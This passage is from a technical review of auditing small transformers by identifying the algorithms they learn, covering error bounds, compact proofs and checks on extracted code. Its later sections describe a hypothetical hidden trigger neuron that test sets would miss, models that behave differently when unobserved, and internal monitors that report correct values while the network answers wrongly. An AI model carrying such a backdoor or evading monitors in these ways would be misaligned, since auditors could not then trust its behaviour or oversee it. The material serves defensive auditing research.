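Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to multiplication. Two-layer transformers learned to copy entries and apply linear maps with an error of about $10^{-8}$, but even an eight-layer transformer had an error of about $10^{-6}$ when multiplying numbers. The team also proved that a single softmax attention head cannot square its inputs exactly. Linear attention does not have this limitation, because its output is a polynomial.

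Even with a suitable architecture, standard training stalled at an error of about $10^{-5}$. Liu and colleagues reduced the random variation in the training gradients and trained three-layer networks to reproduce a single step of gradient descent. One of these networks, applied repeatedly, reached an error of about $10^{-13}$. But the training targets were iterates from gradient descent, so this result does not show that a network would learn the method from problems and answers alone.

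The team also tested a 12-layer transformer on larger targets. Multiplying all the targets by 10 multiplies the solution by 10, so the squared error of gradient descent after a fixed number of steps from zero grows by a factor of 100. The transformer's error grew by a factor of about $10^8$, so it cannot be running an exact version of any solver that is linear in the targets. With the two-number update of Lutz and colleagues, the error would grow by a factor of 100, because the update's attention scores do not depend on the targets.

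Liu and colleagues conclude that standard transformers do not learn proper numerical algorithms. The transformers' failure on larger targets is stronger evidence for this than their limited precision, because a network running a known solver with slightly inaccurate multiplication would also stop improving at some depth. An ordinary implementation of gradient descent can correct earlier errors because it returns to the original data at every step. But the construction of von Oswald and colleagues overwrites the targets as it goes, so an error in an early layer changes the problem all later layers solve.

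## What an auditor can conclude from an identified algorithm

Auditors check a trained network before other people rely on it. They can't rely on test scores alone, because a test covers a small share of the possible inputs. They also want guarantees for untested inputs, predictions of where the network will fail, and a way to detect unwanted computation, such as a hidden rule that changes the answer when a certain pattern appears. An explicit update rule helps with all three because mathematicians can prove theorems about it, although those theorems apply to the network only as far as the network follows the rule.

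### What the convergence theorems promise

Lutz and colleagues proved that EAGLE, the rule they extracted from their matrix-completion network, converges for every input matrix. With $\eta=1/3$, $\gamma=1$ and a scale $\rho$ computed from the current matrix at every step, the number of steps needed to bring the error below $\varepsilon$ is on the order of

$$\log\kappa+\log\log(c/\varepsilon)$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number of $A$ and $c$ depends on the size of the blocks. The limit is the estimate $BA^\dagger C$. A second theorem covers the distributed version. It requires noiseless data, and its step count also depends on how well the machines' data together cover all directions.

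The trained network does not meet these conditions, because its constants are different and its scale is fixed. The theorem also guarantees accuracy only after enough steps, while a network has a fixed number of layers. For $\kappa=1{,}000$, typical of the training data, EAGLE needs about 20 steps to reduce the error in the weakest direction to below a thousandth. The printed proof implies fewer steps because it drops a factor of three from a constant, but this does not change the order of growth. After four layers, more than 99% of that error remains, even with the trained constants.

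The network's test error is nevertheless small, because in the training data the hidden block hardly depends on the weakest direction of $A$. This suggests that the network will fail when $B$ depends strongly on that direction. Such a matrix still satisfies the theorem's conditions, but a four-layer network would leave out most of that direction's contribution to the answer.

The theorem in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* applies more directly, because it describes the trained weights themselves. Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the network's output and the leading eigenspace, and split the start vector into a part $a_\parallel$ inside that space and a part $a_\perp$ perpendicular to it. If $\lambda'$ is the largest eigenvalue below $\lambda_1$, then after $L$ layers

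$$\sin\varphi\le\frac{\lVert a_\perp\rVert}{\lVert a_\parallel\rVert}\left(\frac{\lambda'}{\lambda_1}\right)^L$$

The test data need not resemble the training data. The theorem requires only that the data columns have length one and that the start vector is not exactly perpendicular to the leading eigenspace. However, it describes the limit of infinite training. If training stops earlier, the ratio becomes $(1+c\lambda')/(1+c\lambda_1)$, and an auditor can read $c$ from the weights. The analysis does not cover the small entries that real training leaves elsewhere in the matrices.

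The bound's usefulness depends on the eigenvalues. In 16 dimensions, a random start vector's component perpendicular to the target eigenvector is typically about 3.9 times as long as its component along it. With ten layers and an eigenvalue ratio of 0.75, the bound on $\sin\varphi$ is 0.22, so the angle is at most about 13 degrees. With a ratio of 0.99, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit the angle.

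The unit-length condition also implies a failure that no test on normalised data would reveal. Suppose the data points are $(10,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the start vector has equal components. Then $S$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 2, and the correct answer is the first axis. The first layer makes the second component 50 times smaller than the first. But it also normalises the long data point to length one, so every later layer uses a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, which doubles the second component relative to the first. After ten layers the second component is $2^9/50\approx10$ times as large as the first, and the output is about 84 degrees from the correct answer.

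### From the algorithm to the network

When the extracted algorithm only approximates the network, the difference between them can grow from layer to layer. Let $z_\ell$ be the network's state after layer $\ell$ and $s_\ell$ the algorithm's state after $\ell$ steps, so that $z_{\ell+1}=T(z_\ell)$ and $s_{\ell+1}=F(s_\ell)$. Adding and subtracting $F(z_\ell)$ gives

$$z_{\ell+1}-s_{\ell+1}=\big[T(z_\ell)-F(z_\ell)\big]+\big[F(z_\ell)-F(s_\ell)\big]$$

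The first bracket is the new error that the description makes in this layer, starting from the network's actual state. Let $e$ be an upper limit on its size for every state the network can reach. The second bracket is the old difference after one step of the algorithm. If a step can increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most $K$, the distance $d_\ell=\lVert z_\ell-s_\ell\rVert$ satisfies

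$$d_{\ell+1}\le K\,d_\ell+e$$

Both start from the same input, so $d_0=0$, and repeated substitution gives

$$d_L\le e\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{L-1})$$

With $K=2$ and $e=0.001$, the bound is 0.001 after one layer, 0.003 after two, 0.007 after three and 0.015 after four. An auditor could add 0.015 to the algorithm's own error to get a guaranteed bound on the four-layer network's error. The bound grows to 4.1 after 12 layers and more than a million after 30, so the method is useful for deep networks only if $K$ is close to 1 or below it. With $K=0.5$, the bound never exceeds 0.002, because each step shrinks earlier errors.

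For a polynomial update, $K$ depends on the size of the input. If $A$ starts with norm 1 and $\eta=1/3$, the first data update of EAGLE maps a singular value $\sigma$ to $\sigma-\sigma^3/3$, which has slope $1-\sigma^2$. With the scale fixed, as in the trained network, the slope's magnitude is at most 1 for singular values up to $\sqrt2$ but reaches 8 at $\sigma=3$. An auditor who gives a guarantee for such a network therefore has to state the largest input it covers.

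The faithfulness figures for EAGLE cannot serve as $e$ because they compare complete runs, in which errors from different layers may partly cancel, whereas $e$ concerns a single layer starting from one state. They are also averages, which can hide a large error on a single problem. The largest mean squared difference between the program and the network was $5.27\times10^{-4}$ per entry. That average would be the same if 9,999 of 10,000 problems matched perfectly and the entries of the last one were off by 2.3, about seven times their typical size. Problems missing from the test data, which could well include unusually large matrices, do not affect the average.

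Test data can support a statistical claim. If one layer's error stays below 0.001 on 10,000 random problems, an auditor can be 95% confident that it stays below 0.001 on at least 99.97% of problems from the same distribution. The claim does not cover problems from another distribution, or problems that someone has chosen to make the network fail.

For linear attention, the weights themselves provide a worst-case value. Let $P$ and $Q$ be a layer's two weight products, and $P'$ and $Q'$ their simplified versions. For every state $Z$ with norm at most $R$,

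$$e\le R^3\big(\lVert P-P'\rVert\,\lVert Q\rVert+\lVert P'\rVert\,\lVert Q-Q'\rVert\big)$$

If the products have norm 1 and the simplified versions are off by 0.01, this gives 0.02 for $R=1$ and 0.16 for $R=2$. The calculation requires no test data, but it assumes that the errors combine in the worst possible way.

### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees about trained networks directly. The networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each has a single softmax attention head, no feedforward layer and about 8,300 weights. The team trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

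The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. For the input 39, 39, 39, 40, the number 40 receives 3.4 units of attention, slightly more than the 3 units that the three 39s receive together. An auditor can therefore look for errors by checking whether the ratio falls below 3 for any pair of neighbouring numbers, since three copies of the smaller number would then receive more attention than the larger one.

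A proof here combines a theorem with a computation on the weights to give a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The proof that takes the most compute runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. Another takes less by using the structure of attention, which guarantees that the network is right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, each with at most three distinct numbers. Proofs that take even less compute replace parts of the network with the simple mechanism and assume worst-case values for whatever the mechanism leaves out. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

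| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also use the attention mechanism | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same without the refinement described below | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

The refinement prevents the worst-case assumptions from contradicting each other. Suppose one part of the network contributes $-y$ to a score and another contributes $+y$, where $y$ is 0 or 10. The sum is always 0, but finding the worst case of each part separately gives $-10+0=-10$, which uses $y=10$ for the first part and $y=0$ for the second. Moving the shared dependence on $y$ into one part before minimising removes the contradiction. This change doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

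Gross and colleagues found that proofs using more understanding of the mechanism were generally shorter. When they applied the same type of proof to different networks, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern. The quality of a proof can therefore serve as a measure of faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a general way to evaluate explanations of a network's mechanism. A program receives the weights and the explanation and proves a bound, and the evaluator looks at how tight the bound is and how much computation the program needs.

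The guaranteed percentages describe only average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely, and a few thousand random tests would estimate that average more precisely. A proof is still useful because it identifies particular inputs on which the network is certainly right. Even the 95.31% proof leaves about 790,000 inputs uncovered, but the network answers most of them correctly, so an uncovered input is only weak evidence of a fault.

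Gross and colleagues report that the main obstacle is the growth of small errors. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple approximation of each matrix has only a small error. When the team assumed the worst about how these errors combine, the bound became orders of magnitude larger than the true error, making the guarantee trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors in a real network don't build up. One alternative would be to accept estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

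### A feedforward layer as numerical integration

The networks of Gross and colleagues had no feedforward layer. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer in networks that add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59. They fixed all attention scores so that the network averages the two numbers' representations, and analysed the 512 ReLU neurons that follow. These networks were thought to run the pizza procedure, which requires the feedforward layer to double angles. Earlier researchers had confirmed that it does, but only by running the layer on every input.

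Yip and colleagues found that almost every neuron works mainly with one frequency $k$, measured here in multiples of $2\pi/59$. Each neuron shifts its input wave by an angle $\phi_i$, and its output weights form a wave shifted by almost exactly $2\phi_i$. The angles $\phi_i$ are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral with a known value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

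The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer $c$ equals $a+b$. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. Its angle determines the rectangle's height, and its weights determine the width.

An auditor can use this description to bound the layer's error without running the layer on any input. The part of the curve that needs a bound has a slope of at most 2, so the area of a narrow rectangle cannot be far from the true area. Adding up the possible errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons. In the network the team examined most closely, the proven bound on the relative error was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The bound is loose because the proof cannot account for overestimates in one place partly cancelling underestimates next to them.

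The description did not fit every training run. Of 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons. In these 100, the actual error was below 10% for 82% of the combinations of network and frequency. For those combinations, the median proven bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. The bounds apply to the layer's output, so they do not by themselves guarantee correct answers. Such a guarantee would require the error to be smaller than the gap between the best and second-best scores.

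The most useful result for an auditor came from a mismatch. The pizza formula explained the networks' scores with $R^2=0.86$, while the clock formula, which lacks the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, reached 0.98. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a much weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. This second wave adds a positive multiple of

$$-\cos\big(k(a-b)\big)\,\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

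to the scores. With $x=k(a-b)/2$, the pizza factor $|\cos x|$ is approximately $0.64+0.42\cos2x$. Subtracting a multiple of $\cos2x$ flattens it, which leaves scores close to those of the clock.

An auditor relying on the pizza formula would have predicted weak scores for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle, but the second wave strengthens the scores of exactly these pairs. The 14% of variance that the formula left unexplained included a mechanism that changes which inputs are difficult, and an auditor might have missed it by accepting an $R^2$ of 0.86 as good enough.

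### Checking extracted code

Some networks are designed to be easier to inspect. Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs restrict a network's operations enough that software can convert the trained network into Python code. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, trained such networks on nine tasks and checked whether the code was correct.

One task is to replace each value in a list with the number of times it occurs, so $[1,5,1,2]$ becomes $[2,1,2,1]$. One program for this task got every answer right on a sampled test set. Lee and colleagues then used a solver, which searches for inputs that violate a logical condition, and found that the program returns 6 instead of 7 at every position for a list of seven 4s. The code shows that the program counts the seven 4s correctly, but its list of possible answers stops at 6 because the training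 data contained no example with the answer 7.

The team also ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values. It failed on 42 of them, and each of those 42 contained a value that occurs six or seven times. A tester who drew 2,000 of these lists at random would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with large counts, five retrained networks answered every list correctly.

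In this rare case, an audit uncovered a hidden failure, traced its cause, and led to a repair that was checked completely. The guarantee covers only lists of up to seven values drawn from six symbols. It comes from running every such input, so it does not depend on anyone understanding the code. Reading the code helped explain the failure and suggested the repair, but the missing label did not account for every failure, since 6 was already a possible answer.

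Readable code was less helpful on the harder task of listing distinct values from most to least frequent. For $[1,3,4,3,4,4,4]$ the answer is $[4,3,1]$, but one program returned $[4,4,1]$. In the second position, the correct answer 3 scored slightly higher than 4 until the program added the contribution from its count of the 4s. The count was correct, but the weights applied to it lowered the score of 3 by 8.6 and that of 4 by only 1.4. A probe would have found the correct count, and an intervention would have shown that the program uses it, yet the answer was wrong. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors like this one, but they did not recover the whole algorithm from more than 2,000 lines of code.

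The extracted code can also behave differently from the network it came from. During training, these networks blend several options and only gradually settle on one. At one stage of training on addition, the blended network got 90.5% of complete answers right but the code extracted from it got 14.2% right, so an auditor would have learned little about the network from the code.

### Detecting computation that should not be there

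The second wave in the modular-addition networks was harmless, but a harmful mechanism could be just as easy to miss. Consider a network that runs a known solver exactly, except for one additional neuron that adds

$$100\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top z-5)$$

to the answer, where $z$ is the state and $u$ a fixed direction. If $u^\top z$ normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron is active on about one problem in 3.5 million. In a test of 10,000 problems it would almost certainly never activate, and the solver would appear to describe the network perfectly. Someone who knows $u$ could trigger the neuron at will.

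Matching outputs and average faithfulness would not reveal this neuron. Reading the weights could, if the researcher accounts for every weight, including those that make no difference on test data. The neuron would also raise a worst-case bound, because $e$ would be large for any set of states that includes the trigger. Yip and colleagues similarly point out that unexplained feedforward layers in real networks leave many free parameters, which makes unusual behaviour hard to detect.

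However, a large bound does not show that anything is wrong. Gross and colleagues' networks were right on 99.92% of inputs, but the proofs that took less compute could guarantee only about 70%, and the difference came from the limits of those proofs. An auditor therefore needs a tight bound to rule out hidden computation above a certain size.

### The case for and against auditing large models this way

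The main argument for trying to identify algorithms in large models is that the alternatives rely on the model's outputs. Tests examine outputs on chosen inputs. A model's written reasoning is also an output, and it need not describe the computation that produced the answer. An auditor who suspects that a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it needs evidence beyond its outputs. Gross and colleagues start from the idea of using formal proofs to make powerful AI systems safe, and argue that proofs about large models will have to be compact because checking every input is impossible.

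The results so far come from networks far smaller than any language model, and each study simplified a different part. Lutz and colleagues removed softmax and the feedforward layers from the network that runs EAGLE. Gross and colleagues kept softmax but had no feedforward layer, while Yip and colleagues kept the feedforward layer but fixed the attention scores. Lee and colleagues used restricted forms of both attention and feedforward layers, but their checks slowed sharply as inputs grew longer. For one task, the solver took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven, including a start marker, and did not finish within eight hours at length eight.

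A proof also needs a precise statement of what the network should do. "Return the largest number" is such a statement, but most of what people ask of a language model can't be stated that precisely. For numerical tasks, which can be, other safeguards often take less work. If a network returns an eigenvector $a$, an auditor can multiply it by $S$ to check whether its direction stays the same, although this does not show that $a$ is the leading eigenvector. Someone who needs only the answer to a matrix problem can run EAGLE as an ordinary program, with the constants for which the theorem holds. Identifying a solver inside a network matters most when the network also does other things and nobody can replace it.

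The evidence for an algorithm usually comes from typical inputs, but a large model may use different procedures for different kinds of prompt. Even on a single task, Charton and Narayanan's Collatz networks learned to handle some kinds of input and not others. An auditor who identifies a solver from typical prompts has therefore learned little about rare prompts for which the model uses a different procedure.

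That several algorithms can fit one network weakens some conclusions and leaves others untouched.

| Conclusion | Effect if several algorithms fit |
|---|---|
| The network's error stays below a proven bound | None, because the proof is about the network and not about the name of its algorithm |
| A formula that matches every layer converges | None, if the candidates are different descriptions of the same formula |
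| The network will fail on a certain input | None if all candidates predict the failure, otherwise open until someone tries the input |
| The network stores a certain quantity in a certain place | Weakened, because other candidates may not use that quantity |
| Changing one component will correct a behaviour | Weakened until an intervention confirms it |
| The network computes nothing else | Not supported by a good fit, and requires a worst-case bound on the remainder |

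The eigenvector network illustrates the second row, since the bound on its angle is the same whether researchers call its layer a power step or gradient ascent. For the softmax regression network of Fu and colleagues, the candidates include two different methods, Newton–Schulz iteration and BFGS. Both make fast progress on ill-conditioned problems, so an auditor can expect the network to do the same on problems like those in the experiments. The auditor cannot conclude which approximate inverse, if any, the network stores, because the two methods use different ones.

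The difference between a quantity that can be read and one that the network uses matters for monitoring, where an auditor reads an internal quantity while the network runs and raises an alarm if it looks wrong. In the digit-extraction networks of Darade and Thorat, a monitor that reads the quotient from the token where it is readable but unused could show the correct value while the network returns the wrong digit.
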